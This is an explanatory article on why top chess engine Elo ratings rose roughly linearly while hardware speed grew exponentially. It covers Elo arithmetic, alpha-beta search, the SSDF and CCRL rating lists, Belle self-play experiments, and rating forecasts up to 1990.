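# The steady linear rise in computer chess ratings

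## How chess programs search and how their strength is rated

An Elo rating measures the chess strength of a person or an engine, which is a program that plays chess. From the mid-1980s to the early 2020s, the rating of the best engines rose roughly linearly, by some 40 to 50 points a year, while the speed of the computers running them grew exponentially. *Chess ability of the best computers* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) charts the rise in ratings, using the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) and some data from the website Chess.com.

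The two curves suggest a poor return, since the same yearly rating gain takes more and more computing. Whether that is right depends on what a rating point measures and how an engine uses extra speed.

### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo, a physicist in Wisconsin, began work on the system for the United States Chess Federation in 1959, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) assumes that a player's performances scatter around an average level in the bell shape of the normal distribution, and he sets the standard deviation at 200 points. Nobody can observe a "performance" directly, only results, so the scale ties gaps in rating to results. In the form now most common, the tie is

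expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The expected score is the average number of points per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half. A score of 0.75 can therefore come from three wins and a loss, or from two wins and two draws.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
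| 100 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

FIDE uses a printed table, and an older section of its handbook, *Some comments on the Rating system*, calls the formula a close approximation to it. The two differ only when the rating gap is wide. The table in the rating regulations that FIDE (2023) approved lists an expected score of 0.92 for a 400-point gap and 1.0 for any gap above 735 points.

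Testers mostly use the formula backwards. They play a match, note the share of points E that one side scored, and compute the rating gap as 400 × log10(E/(1−E)). An engine that scores 75% comes out 191 Elo points stronger. Because the scale is logarithmic, every 400 Elo points multiply the ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is exponential growth in that ratio. An engine that gains 45 Elo points a year, for example, raises its ratio against an unchanged opponent by about 30% each year.

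The zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. Elo compared his scale to Fahrenheit and Celsius, and wrote that "it is only differences on the scale that have real significance." He kept 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because American players were used to it.

A chess rating measures strength only relative to the pool of players that produced it. The volunteer testing group CCRL keeps separate rating lists for several forms of the game. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the engine Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, although both lists cover variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. The engine's skill is the same on both lists, and the 264-point gap comes from differences in opponents and conditions.

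Comparing ratings between people and machines requires even more caution. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, counts only a few hundred games from all the notable human–computer matches played under tournament conditions in forty years, and notes that games between computers do not count toward human ratings. Human ratings are still useful reference points. By convention, 2200 marks a master. FIDE's title rules (2024) require an international master to have reached 2400 and a grandmaster 2500, along with qualifying tournament results. Garry Kasparov reached 2851 on the July 1999 list, according to ChessBase's *The highest rated players of all time* (2010), and Magnus Carlsen's 2882 from May 2014 was still the human record according to ChessBase's *Assault on the Carlsen record?* (2025). Above that level, there are no human results to check an engine's rating against. By the rating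 formula, an engine rated 3600 should score 98% against Carlsen at his peak, but this compares ratings from two pools of players that have rarely played each other.

### How an engine looks ahead

In a typical chess position, the side to move has 30 to 40 legal moves. Each leads to a new position with 30 to 40 replies, and so on, which forms a branching tree. One move by one side is a ply, the unit of search depth. Each position the engine examines is a node, and nodes per second measure its speed on a given machine.

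Hardly any line in the tree reaches the end of the game, so the engine has to stop somewhere and estimate. Its evaluation function scores the position, usually in hundredths of a pawn. In the traditional design that Regan describes, a knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000, with corrections for factors such as mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The estimate is crude in the middle of an exchange, so engines search captures and checks further until the position is quiet.

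The engine then uses minimax to carry the numbers back up the tree. It keeps the highest value among the moves when it is White's turn and the lowest when it is Black's. The value that reaches the top is what White can secure against best play, as far as the search can tell. At 35 moves per position, minimax requires an impractical amount of computation. Four plies lead to about 1.5 million final positions, and eight plies lead to more than two trillion.

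Alpha-beta pruning removes most of that work without changing the answer. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves White slightly better whatever Black does. It then tries move B and finds that the first reply it checks wins a knight for Black. White will never prefer B to A, so the engine can drop B without examining the other thirty-odd replies. Pruning saves more work when the engine tries strong replies early. In the best case, it must consider every move for one side but only one good reply for the other, so the tree branches fully only on every second ply. With L moves per position, the work for depth D then falls from L^D to about L^(D/2), or (√L)^D. For L = 35, this is equivalent to searching about 5.9 moves per position.

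That figure is an effective branching factor, the number by which the work multiplies when the search goes one ply deeper. Regan puts it at about 6 for an engine that relies on good cutoffs alone, which is a fair figure for early programs. Later programs got it below 2. They store results for positions already searched in a large table in memory, since different move orders often lead to the same position. More important, engines began to take calculated risks. With late move reductions, an engine ranks the moves using a shallower search, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. With the null-move technique, it lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the opponent is still in trouble after that, the engine stops searching that line.

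These methods make programs play better, but they give up the guarantee that came with alpha-beta. Regan notes that halving the depth for low-ranked moves can hide a subtle checkmate n plies away until the search reaches a nominal depth of 2n. Depth figures from different decades are therefore not directly comparable.

The arithmetic of depth follows directly. Thinking time is roughly proportional to the number of nodes, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* puts it, and the number of nodes grows as the effective branching factor raised to the power of the depth. Turned round, depth grows with the logarithm of speed:

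extra plies = log(speed-up) / log(effective branching factor)

If each extra ply multiplies the search time by 6, a computer 100 times as fast can search about 2.6 plies deeper in the same time. If the factor is 2, it can search about 6.6 plies deeper. An extra ply takes about 2.6 doublings of speed in the first case and one in the second, so hardware that doubles in speed at regular intervals deepens the search linearly. If each extra ply also added a fixed number of rating points, exponential growth in hardware speed would fully explain the linear rise in ratings. Experiments to test that condition, which pruning doesn't determine, began in the late 1970s.

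### How a rating list is made

A person's rating changes after each event because people improve and age. A given version of an engine on a given machine stays equally strong, at least if the testers stop it from learning between games. Testers can therefore pool all its games and compute one rating from its score and the strength of its opponents.

SSDF has rated chess programs since 1984, with members playing the games on computers in their own homes. According to its 1995 answers to common questions, a standard match is 20 games at 40 moves in two hours, the pace of serious human tournaments. Each engine has a computer to itself, and testers avoid pairing engines more than 400 points apart because the results carry little information. By the end of 1994 the association had played over 40,000 games. Old games stay in the calculation, which makes the ratings more stable. By May 2023 the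 total was 162,991 games by 435 "computers", according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), where a "computer" means an engine together with the machine it ran on.

Every rating has a margin of error. SSDF gives the example of Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium, rated 2440 with margins of +54 and −49, which means there is a 95% chance that its true rating lies between 2391 and 2494. On a list of 60 entries, about three true ratings should fall outside their margins, but nobody knows which. The margins narrow slowly as an engine plays more games. In the CCRL report of September 2026, an engine with 463 games has a margin of 21 points either way, and one with 6,418 games still has a margin of 8.

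Plotting the best rating of each year overstates strength on average, because the top entry tends to be there partly through luck. SSDF denied that new entries tend to start too high, since half of the 28 engines it had followed rose and half fell. But it added that most of those that fell had been highly rated, which it attributed to chance. Selecting engines for their high ratings would produce the same pattern. One machine, the Mephisto Polgar, entered at 2057 after 94 games and had fallen to 1973 after 1,693. An error of that size equals nearly two years of the long-run trend, though it has little effect on the slope over four decades.

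The overall level of the SSDF list is set separately from the gaps between programs. SSDF fixed the level with several hundred games between computers and Swedish players in serious tournaments, and estimated that American ratings ran about 150 points higher than Swedish ones. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records a series of reductions between 1985 and 1989 that add up to roughly 180 points, and another 100 points in 2000, because the top engines looked too high beside human players. These reductions don't reflect any change in how the programs played, so comparing the published figures for 1999 and 2001 understates the progress in between by 100 points unless the 2000 reduction is added back.

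The test machines changed too, which bears most directly on the puzzle of the two curves. In 1993 and 1994, about half of SSDF's PC testers had 486 processors at 33 MHz and half had faster ones. The first Pentiums had arrived by early 1995. By the time of *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020), the newest platform was an eight-core AMD Ryzen at 3.6 GHz. In the May 2023 list, the same engine, Arasan 23.4, is rated 3524 on that Ryzen and 3439 on an older four-core Intel machine. The 85-point gap comes from the hardware, though its size is approximate because the ratings are based on 160 and 361 games. A rise in the best SSDF rating therefore reflects both better programs and faster computers, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from the list alone.

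CCRL, which began in 2005, tries to have an engine on a single processor search a comparable number of nodes on any computer. Its volunteers also own machines of all ages, so each of them first runs a benchmark program and adjusts the clock to match a reference machine. Under the original rules, the benchmark took 48 seconds on the reference machine, and the time limit there was 40 minutes for 40 moves. A tester whose computer needed 55 seconds allowed 46 minutes. The reference is now an Intel i7-4770K at 3.5 GHz with 15 minutes for 40 moves. This allows about the same amount of searching as before, since CCRL had already equated 40 minutes on its old reference machine with roughly 15 on modern ones.

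SSDF also lets each engine use its own library of opening moves and think during the opponent's turn, whereas CCRL switches both features off and gives both sides the same general openings. CCRL's games are shorter and far more numerous. The blitz list of CCRL (2026) is based on 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs. Because thinking time is set relative to one machine, a rise on a CCRL list mainly reflects better programs. Hardware can still affect the ratings, because CCRL also lists engines that run on four or eight processors at once and counts the benefit as the engine's own. The single-processor entries therefore show improvements in the programs most clearly.

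Even the size of a rating gap depends somewhat on the method of calculation. The chess programmer Larry Kaufman compared CCRL with CEGT, another volunteer list, in a forum post titled *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* The two lists agree at around 3500. For engines of strong amateur level (about 2100 to 2400), CCRL's ratings are higher by perhaps 200 to 250 points, which Kaufman attributes to the different programs the two groups use to calculate ratings from results. The climb from strong amateur level to 3500 is therefore roughly 200 points shorter on CCRL than on CEGT, for much the same engines.

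## The late 1970s to 1983: the first measurements of what extra speed is worth

Only the results of games can show how many rating points an extra ply is worth. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) could trace attempts to measure this with real programs back only to 1978, when Gillogly and Monty Newborn worked on the question independently. Gillogly plotted playing strength against "machine power" on a logarithmic scale. Newborn counted the positions that various programs searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, and compared the counts with the programs' tournament ratings.

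Newborn's rule of thumb was that doubling the speed of a brute-force program, one that searches every move to a set depth, adds 100 rating points. But the programs behind this kind of evidence differed in more than speed. A team with a fast computer might also have written a better evaluation function, and comparing its program with others would wrongly attribute the whole difference in rating to the computer. Playing a program against a copy of itself, with only the search depth changed, avoids this problem.

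### Belle against Belle

Ken Thompson, the co-creator of Unix, was the first to do this. He and Joe Condon had built a dedicated chess computer called Belle at Bell Laboratories. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Belle began as software searching 200 positions a second, and custom circuits eventually raised that to about 160,000. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* presents it as a leading example of the brute-force approach. That made Belle a good subject for the test, because a six-ply search by a brute-force machine covers roughly every line of play to that depth, unlike one by a later, more selective program.

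Newborn later dated both of Thompson's experiments to the late 1970s, although they appeared in print in 1982 and 1983. In the first, versions of Belle that searched one ply apart played 20-game matches, from three plies against four up to seven against eight, for 100 games in all. Newborn gives two of the scores. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version.

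The rating formula turns these scores into gaps:

- 16 points to 4 is a ratio of 4, and 400 × log10(4) ≈ 241 points.
- 14.5 points to 5.5 is a ratio of 2.64, and 400 × log10(2.64) ≈ 168 points.

Over the whole experiment, the gain averaged 246 points per ply by Heinz's reckoning, with no sign of a decline at greater depths.

For the second experiment, Condon and Thompson used six versions, searching from four to nine plies, and had every version play every other, including versions two or more plies apart. Each of the 15 pairings played 20 games, for a total of 300, so each version's rating was now based on 100 games. Each extra ply added an average of 217 rating points. Between four and six plies, the results agreed with Newborn's rule, but at greater depths the ratings rose more slowly than the rule predicted. Condon and Thompson left any major conclusions to the reader.

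Later accounts disagree somewhat about where the slowdown began. Newborn places it at ratings above 2000, Regan places it beyond depth seven, and Heinz sees only a slight hint of it from six plies onward. The small number of games makes it hard to say more.

### How much twenty games can show

Heinz gives the standard error of a score as √(w(1−w)/n), where w is the share of points won and n is the number of games. For the match between four and five plies, w is 0.725 and n is 20, so the standard error is about 0.10 and the 95% range for the true scoring rate is 0.53 to 0.92. The measured gap was 168 rating points, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 20 to about 425. The formula counts a draw as half a win and half a loss, which overstates the spread somewhat when many games end in draws, but the measurement would still be imprecise after correcting for this.

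The apparent fall from 241 to 168 points between the first two matches comes from a difference of one and a half games. That is too small to be evidence of a slowdown, but a real slowdown of that size could also easily have gone unnoticed.

For a long time, people underestimated how many games such a test needs. Arsenault (1999), in *Suggested chess experiment*, proposed much the same test on an internet newsgroup and guessed that 16 games per match would give 95% confidence. Heinz replied in the same thread that it takes about 500 games to establish a difference of 70 points and about 1,000 for one of 40 to 50. If Belle's four- and five-ply versions had played 1,000 games with the same percentage score, the range for their rating difference would have narrowed to roughly 145 to 193 points.

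The averages are more reliable than the individual match results. By the same formula, the 246-point average from the first experiment has a margin of roughly 80 points either way, so an extra ply clearly made Belle much stronger. Self-play tests of other programs up to 1997 gave similar averages, from 195 to 232 points per ply. The Belle data can't show whether the eighth ply was worth less than the fourth. Heinz reanalysed all of these early experiments, which were much shorter than later tests, and concluded that none had enough games per match to decide this.

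A rating gap measured in self-play also may not equal the gap against other opponents. Two copies of Belle have the same evaluation function and therefore the same misjudgements, so the deeper copy finds nearly everything the shallower one finds, and more. An extra ply might bring a smaller advantage against a program with different strengths.

### From deeper search to a straight line

Newborn's rule gives the rating gain per doubling of speed, while Thompson's experiments measured it per ply. Converting between them requires the effective branching factor, which Condon and Thompson took to be 5.5, so an extra ply takes log2(5.5) ≈ 2.46 doublings of speed. At 100 points per doubling, a ply should add about 246 points, which they rounded to 250. The first experiment's average was also 246, though the data are not precise enough to support so close a match. The second experiment's 217 points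 per ply come to about 88 points per doubling.

Belle's speed rose from 200 to 160,000 positions a second, an 800-fold increase, or 9.6 doublings. With a branching factor of 5.5, that is enough to search 3.9 plies deeper. Newborn's rule predicts a gain of about 960 rating points from this, but the second experiment suggests that the rule overestimates the gain from the last ply or two.

With these pieces, it takes four steps to get from exponentially faster computers to a linear rise in ratings:

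1. In a fixed time, search depth grows with the logarithm of speed: D = constant + log2(speed)/log2(B), where D is the depth in plies and B is the effective branching factor.
2. Suppose that each extra ply adds the same number of points, p. Then rating = constant + p × D.
3. Substituting the first equation into the second gives rating = a + b × log2(speed), where b = p/log2(B). This is the logarithmic law, and b is the number of Elo points per doubling.
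4. If speed doubles every T years, log2(speed) goes up by 1/T each year. The rating then rises by b/T points a year, every year.

Chess programmers have often used a figure of 70 rating points per doubling of speed for later programs. This gives 70/1.5 ≈ 47 points a year if speed doubles every 18 months, or 35 if it doubles every 24 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) puts the actual improvement at around fifty points a year over four decades.

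The agreement shows that a linear rise of about the right size needs no special explanation, but it doesn't prove that hardware caused the whole rise. Programmers were improving the software over the same decades, and if faster computers alone had added 47 points a year, better programs could account for almost none of the rise. The total also stays linear only if software adds a fairly steady amount each year or happens to offset changes in the contribution from hardware, and the four steps don't ensure either.

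The first step is a matter of counting, and it holds for any program whose branching factor stays roughly constant as it searches deeper. The fourth depends on the computer industry. The second has to be measured, because nothing in the search algorithm makes the ninth ply as valuable as the fifth. An extra ply helps only if it leads the program to choose a better move and the improvement affects the result.

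In 1985, Newborn looked at the first part of this directly. He had Belle search 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies and recorded when a deeper search led it to prefer a new move. Heinz notes that Newborn's data correlated closely with Thompson's self-play results.

The second step must also fail eventually, because extra speed can't improve the results of a program that already plays perfectly. In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled a gain of a hundred points for every doubling of speed in the early 1980s. He called the curve "asymptotic" but said Belle was still on the steep part, so one couldn't tell where it would flatten out. He had also roughly estimated, without taking the figure very seriously, that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

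That estimate seems to allow for a considerable slowdown. Thompson thought Belle at eight plies was probably worth about 2300. Bobby Fischer's peak rating, the highest any human had reached by then, was 2785. To close that gap in four or five plies, a program would have to gain about 100 to 120 points per ply, about half of what Belle had gained in self-play. If the gain had stayed at 217 points per ply, a program would have reached Fischer's level at just over ten plies.

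Points per ply are also a poor unit for comparing programs from different eras. If each doubling of speed adds 100 points, a ply would be worth only 100 points instead of 250 to a later program with a branching factor of 2, even though that program would gain just as much from a faster computer. Points per doubling avoid this problem because they don't depend on what a program counts as a ply.

### Whether the Elo scale makes the line straight

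The logarithmic law sounds like a law of shrinking returns, because each further 100 points takes as many doublings as the last. Written in terms of results instead of ratings, it looks different. A rating gap of d means odds (points won to points lost) of 10^(d/400). If the gap comes entirely from one computer being faster, and each doubling is worth b points, then

odds = (speed ratio)^α, where α = b/(400 × log10(2)) ≈ b/120

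Neumann and Gros (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that if a player's rating rises with the logarithm of computing, the player's strength rises as a power of computing. They give each player a strength number, and a player's expected score is that number divided by the sum of both players' numbers. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength number.

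If each doubling of speed adds 70 points, α is about 0.58 and each doubling multiplies the odds by 10^(70/400) ≈ 1.5. A thousandfold speed advantage multiplies them by about 55. The table gives the same conversion for other gains per doubling, along with the yearly rise in rating.

| Elo per doubling | Odds multiplied by | Expected score with twice the speed | Points a year, speed doubling every 18 months | Points a year, speed doubling every 24 months |
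|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 33 | 25 |
| 70 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 47 | 35 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 0.64 | 67 | 50 |
| 120 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 80 | 60 |

Researchers have found similar power laws in other board games. Neumann and Gros trained programs that learn by playing themselves at Connect Four and Pentago, and found an exponent of 0.55 for both, or about 66 points per doubling. This is close to the chess figure, but probably by coincidence, since they varied training compute and not the speed of play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) also reports that ratings in Hex rise with the logarithm of training compute, and Neumann and Gros put the exponent for Hex at about 1.3, or about 157 points per doubling. In Connect Four, where a solver can supply perfect moves, the trend held until the programs came close to perfect play.

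The straight line in chess ratings is partly a product of the scale. An engine that starts 800 points below a fixed opponent and gains 45 points a year would score about 1% against it at the start, 50% after 18 years, and about 99% after 36. The same results form an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends, when plotted as percentages, exponential growth when plotted as odds, and a straight line only when plotted as Elo ratings.

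Grace points out that progress that slows by one measure always speeds up by some other. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses chess as an example. A win rate can't exceed 100%, but in a game without draws the strength rating behind it has no upper limit. Further rating gains are worth nothing to someone who only wants to beat the world champion, because a cheap smartphone can already do that, but they are worth a great deal to someone trying to beat the best current engine.

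Researchers who fit such curves use a logarithm deliberately. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits ratings as a linear function of the logarithm of compute, rather than the power law it would otherwise have used, because Elo is already a logarithmic measure.

Because the rating scale is logarithmic, the plot is straight only if an engine's odds against a fixed opponent grow by a constant percentage each year. If the odds had grown by a constant amount instead, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, the yearly gains would have been 120, 70 and 50 Elo points, and the plot would have flattened quickly. Whether the odds grow by a constant percentage depends on the results of games.

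Gaps on the Elo scale are supposed to add up, which is another reason to think the scale is more than an arbitrary choice. If Belle gains 241 points from the fourth ply and 168 from the fifth, the five-ply version should be 409 points stronger than the three-ply version, and the three-ply version should score about 1.7 points out of 20 against it. But the gaps might not add up. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* points out that Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, so Elo ratings are useless for that game.

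The assumption seems to hold well for copies of one program searching to different depths. In Arsenault's thread, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt posted the full table of results from a 1990 experiment with the chess computer Hitech, in which versions searching four to nine plies played 16 games against each other. Predicting from the scores between neighbouring versions gives the deeper version about 15.1, 14.4, 14.9 and 15.2 points out of 16 in the four pairings two plies apart, from six against four plies up to nine against seven. It scored 14.5, 14.5, 15 and 15. The matches are short, but they show no sign that the scale distorts the gaps.

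People were still arguing about the question in December 2024, in the forum thread Banks started, *Progress over the last 18 years*. Dann Corbit held that chess strength on the Elo scale is exponential, so it is far harder to add points to a strong engine than to a weak one. Christopher Whittington objected that Elo can only be called exponential in comparison with some other measure of chess strength, and there isn't one. He thought it looked fairly linear when plotted against time or effort.

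Whittington is right that there is no independent measure of chess strength, but computing speed can stand in for one. A rating gain can be expressed as the speed-up that would have produced it in an unchanged program. At 70 points per doubling of speed, a gain of 45 points is equivalent to making the computer about 1.6 times as fast, so gaining 45 points every year is equivalent to exponential growth in speed. The accuracy of this conversion depends on the figure for points per doubling. If a doubling added only 35 points at higher speeds, the same 45-point gain would be equivalent to making the computer 2.4 times as fast.

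## 1984 to 1997: a straight line on the Swedish rating list, and forecasts drawn from it

Belle's self-play matches measured how much speed strengthened one program. Measuring how quickly the best programs were improving required testing each new one against the old ones, year after year. Göran Grottling, a Swedish journalist, started the SSDF rating list in 1984, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Göran Grottling*. When the German-language magazine Modul interviewed Grottling, the testers were playing 300 to 400 games a month. Roughly ten people produced about 90% of the results, often by running two or three games at once.

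The first year-end leader was the Novag Super Constellation, a tabletop chess computer built around the 6502, an 8-bit processor common in early home computers.

| Year | Rating | Leader | Test machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | Novag Super Constellation | 4 MHz 6502 |
| 1985 | 1827 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 12 MHz 68000 |
| 1986 | 1827 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 12 MHz 68000 |
| 1987 | 1923 | Mephisto Dallas | 14 MHz 68020 |
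| 1988 | 1993 | Mephisto MM 4 Turbo Kit | 16 MHz 6502 |
| 1989 | 2027 | Mephisto Portorose | 12 MHz 68020 |
| 1990 | 2138 | Mephisto Portorose | 36 MHz 68030 |
| 1991 | 2127 | Mephisto Vancouver | 36 MHz 68030 |
| 1992 | 2174 | Chess Machine Schröder 3.0 | 30 MHz ARM2 |
| 1993 | 2235 | Mephisto Genius 2.0 | 50–66 MHz 486 |
| 1995 | 2306 | MChess Pro 5.0 | 90 MHz Pentium |
| 1996 | 2337 | Rebel 8.0 | 90 MHz Pentium |
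| 1997 | 2418 | HIARCS 6.0 | 200 MHz Pentium MMX |

The series has no entry for 1994. A straight line fitted to the entries from 1985 to 1997 rises by 49 points a year, and each of those entries lies within 65 points of it. The 1984 entry is about 150 points below that line. Including it raises the fitted slope to 53 points a year, and a line drawn from the first entry to the last rises by 61. The choice of starting year therefore matters a good deal in a series this short.

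One pair of entries comes close to a controlled test of hardware. Mephisto Portorose led the list in 1989 at 12 MHz and again in 1990 at 36 MHz, with a rating 111 points higher. Tripling the clock speed is about 1.6 doublings, so the gain works out to 70 points per doubling, the figure chess programmers have often used. The data are too imprecise to support such a close match, because the two processors were different models and each rating has its own margin of error.

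### Cuts to the level of the list

SSDF lowered the ratings on its list by roughly 180 points in total between 1985 and 1989. The Chessprogramming wiki dates 72 of those points to 1985, about 20 to 1986 and 70 to 1989. A cut does not change the slope if it was also applied to the ratings from all earlier years. But if the table gives each rating as SSDF first printed it, the cuts made after 1985 cause it to understate progress by about 110 points, and the true slope from 1985 to 1997 is about 58 points a year instead of 49.

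The ratings in the table seem to include reductions that SSDF made later. SSDF lowered its ratings by another 100 points in 2000, yet the top rating in the same series was 2594 at the end of 1999 and 2607 a year later, on the same type of machine, so the 1999 figure probably already includes the cut. Mephisto Amsterdam also has the same rating in 1985 and 1986, although the list dropped by about 20 points in 1986.

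The Super Constellation's rating in the table, 1631, also fits a lowered list much better than the original one. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Super Constellation*, a 3 MHz prototype had a performance rating of 1981 at the 1983 U.S. Open. Subtracting 150 points for the difference between American and Swedish ratings leaves about 1830. The cuts of 1985 to 1989 lower that to roughly 1650, and the cut of 2000 lowers it to 1550. This evidence comes from a single tournament, but 49 points a year still looks like a better estimate than 58.

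It is less clear whether those were 49 points on the human scale. Tomic argued in a forum post, *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* (2000), that the list rated the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low. Programs had much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, and weaknesses, such as strategy, so a program with slightly better tactics would beat other programs more heavily than it would beat people. Lowering the whole list cannot fix this, because it leaves the gaps between programs unchanged.

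SSDF's adjustments to the level of its list were all downward, which fits Tomic's argument. If the level was right after the 1989 cut and the top programs were 100 points too high by 2000, about 9 points of their yearly gain would not have shown up in games against people, and the slope on the human scale would be nearer 40 points a year than 49. But people were also learning how to play against computers, which would lower the programs' results against them even if the rating gaps on the list were accurate.

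### Slopes of 40, 46 and 50 points a year

Grace also used the year-end leaders and found fairly smooth progress of 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. Two charts that start earlier show slower rises. In *Computer Chess*, a 1994 article for the magazine Dr. Dobb's, L. Stephen Coles measured a slope of 40 points a year on a chart that starts in 1950. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) charted a rise from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, an average of about 46 points a year.

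Part of the disagreement arises because the estimates track different machines. Coles and Moravec followed the best chess computer of any kind, including supercomputers and purpose-built hardware, whereas SSDF tested what its members could run at home. AI Magazine (1988) reported that Hitech, a special-purpose machine at Carnegie Mellon University, reached an American rating of 2233 in October 1985. That is about 2080 on the Swedish scale, some 250 points above that year's SSDF leader. By 2007 the strongest programs ran on ordinary PCs. Closing a 250-point gap over 22 years adds about 11 points a year to the slope of the Swedish list, enough to explain the difference between Grace's figure and Coles's. The exaggerated gaps that Tomic described could also explain it. Both corrections are rough, and applying them in full would bring the slope to about 30 points a year, so at least one is probably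 too large.

The early ratings on the longer charts are poorly supported. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) could not find the sources for Coles's or Moravec's early figures. Coles's chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, although the first complete chess program dates from around 1957. Moravec's starting point strongly affects the slope. If the 1956 machine's rating should have been 400, the average rise to 1997 would be 56 points a year, and if it should have been 1200, the rise would be 37.

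The charts also share some data, so they confirm one another less than their number suggests. A third chart, which Luke Muehlhauser compiled in 2011 and Grace reprints, takes ten of its points from Moravec's book and several later ones from the SSDF list.

A safer starting point is 1966, when Richard Greenblatt's program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology played at the level of a weak tournament player, roughly 1400 to 1500 on the American scale for human players. By 1990 the best machine was rated 2552 on the same scale, a gain of 44 to 48 points a year.

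Even these ratings rest on few games. Regan counts at most a dozen under standard conditions for each major version of a machine, while the United States federation calls any rating based on 25 games or fewer provisional. Regan tried to work around this shortage by using a strong modern engine to estimate ratings from the moves themselves. This method rates Chess 4.7's play in its 1978 match against the international master David Levy at 2120, plus or minus 490 points. Regan concludes that early estimates of computer ratings were basically right, but margins that wide are also consistent with quite different slopes.

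The best human rating was rising by about 2 points a year, and Coles forecast that his line for machines would cross it in 1997 at about 2,820, with a tolerance of "some 10 points". A machine did beat the world champion in a match in 1997, but the method was less precise than that result suggests. The gap was closing by 38 points a year, so an error of 100 points in the machine's rating at the time of the forecast would have moved the date by more than two and a half years.

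Coles warned that the straight line might bend into an S-shaped curve, but he also thought that the line's forecast was too cautious. IBM was building a machine with a thousand processors, which people expected to reach a rating of 3,400. He therefore suggested that the crossing might come as early as 1994, an estimate that proved less accurate than the straight-line forecast.

### Levy and Newborn on the value of a ply

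Levy and Monty Newborn, in a 1991 book that Grace discusses, used the historical rise in ratings to support an estimate of the gain from faster hardware. They found that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs' ratings rose by about 200 points for each extra ply that faster machines let them search. This roughly agreed with Thompson's self-play results for Belle.

Grace objects that the argument credits hardware with the whole rise, which requires roughly zero progress in software over those eleven years. She adds that programs were already rated above 2000 for most of the period, and in Belle's matches the gain per ply seemed to shrink above that level. Hardware should therefore have added less than 200 points per ply, with better programs accounting for the rest of the rise.

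Hitech is good evidence for Grace's side. Its designer, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, described its progress in a May 1990 newsgroup post, to which Hsu (1990) replied. Hitech's rating rose from 2150 when it started playing in 1985 to 2413 five years later, with no increase in hardware speed. Some of that gain may have come from fixing a new machine's early faults. But even after October 1985, when its rating was 2233, it gained 180 points in four and a half years, or about 39 a year, from changes to the program.

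The home computers support the same conclusion. The leaders of 1984 and 1988 both used a 6502 processor, at 4 and 16 MHz, and their ratings differ by 362 points. Two doublings of speed, at 70 to 100 points each, account for 140 to 200 of those points. Better programs, perhaps helped by more memory, would have to account for the other 160 to 220. The 1984 leader, the Super Constellation, is rated below the trend, so this may overstate the gain from better programs, but that gain is unlikely to be zero.

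If half of the rise between 1978 and 1989 came from software, an extra ply was worth about 100 points, and Coles gives the same figure for play above master level. The estimate based on Mephisto Portorose is higher, about 180 points per ply, assuming 70 points per doubling of speed and a sixfold increase in speed for each extra ply. The evidence from the 1980s is too limited to choose between the two estimates, although the difference mattered a great deal to anyone planning a machine to beat the world champion.

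### Two projections from 1990

Berliner's team and a group of graduate students under Feng-hsiung Hsu, both at Carnegie Mellon, had reached opposite views on that question. Hsu's group had built Deep Thought, a machine based on a custom chip. In 1988 it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament game. By the summer of 1990 it was examining 750,000 positions a second, about six times as many as Hitech, and most of its designers had moved to IBM.

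Berliner and colleagues ran extensive self-play experiments, which Regan summarises. They found that once one program had much more chess knowledge than another, the weaker one could not make up the difference by searching slightly deeper. They also noted that earlier projections had repeatedly overestimated the gains from searching deeper. They concluded that more depth, without more knowledge, "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess."

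In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) planned a successor to Deep Thought that would be a thousand times faster. It would examine a billion positions a second and search 14 or 15 plies deep in most cases, and 30 to 60 along forcing lines. They wrote that it would play at 3400 if the relation between speed and strength held, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record rating at the time. They thought it might defeat him as soon as 1992.

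The 800 points follow from the Belle results. With a branching factor of 6, a thousandfold speed-up adds log(1000)/log(6) ≈ 3.9 plies, or about 770 points at 200 points per ply. The projection therefore depended on the twelfth or fourteenth ply adding as many points as the fifth, although those depths were well beyond any Belle had searched.

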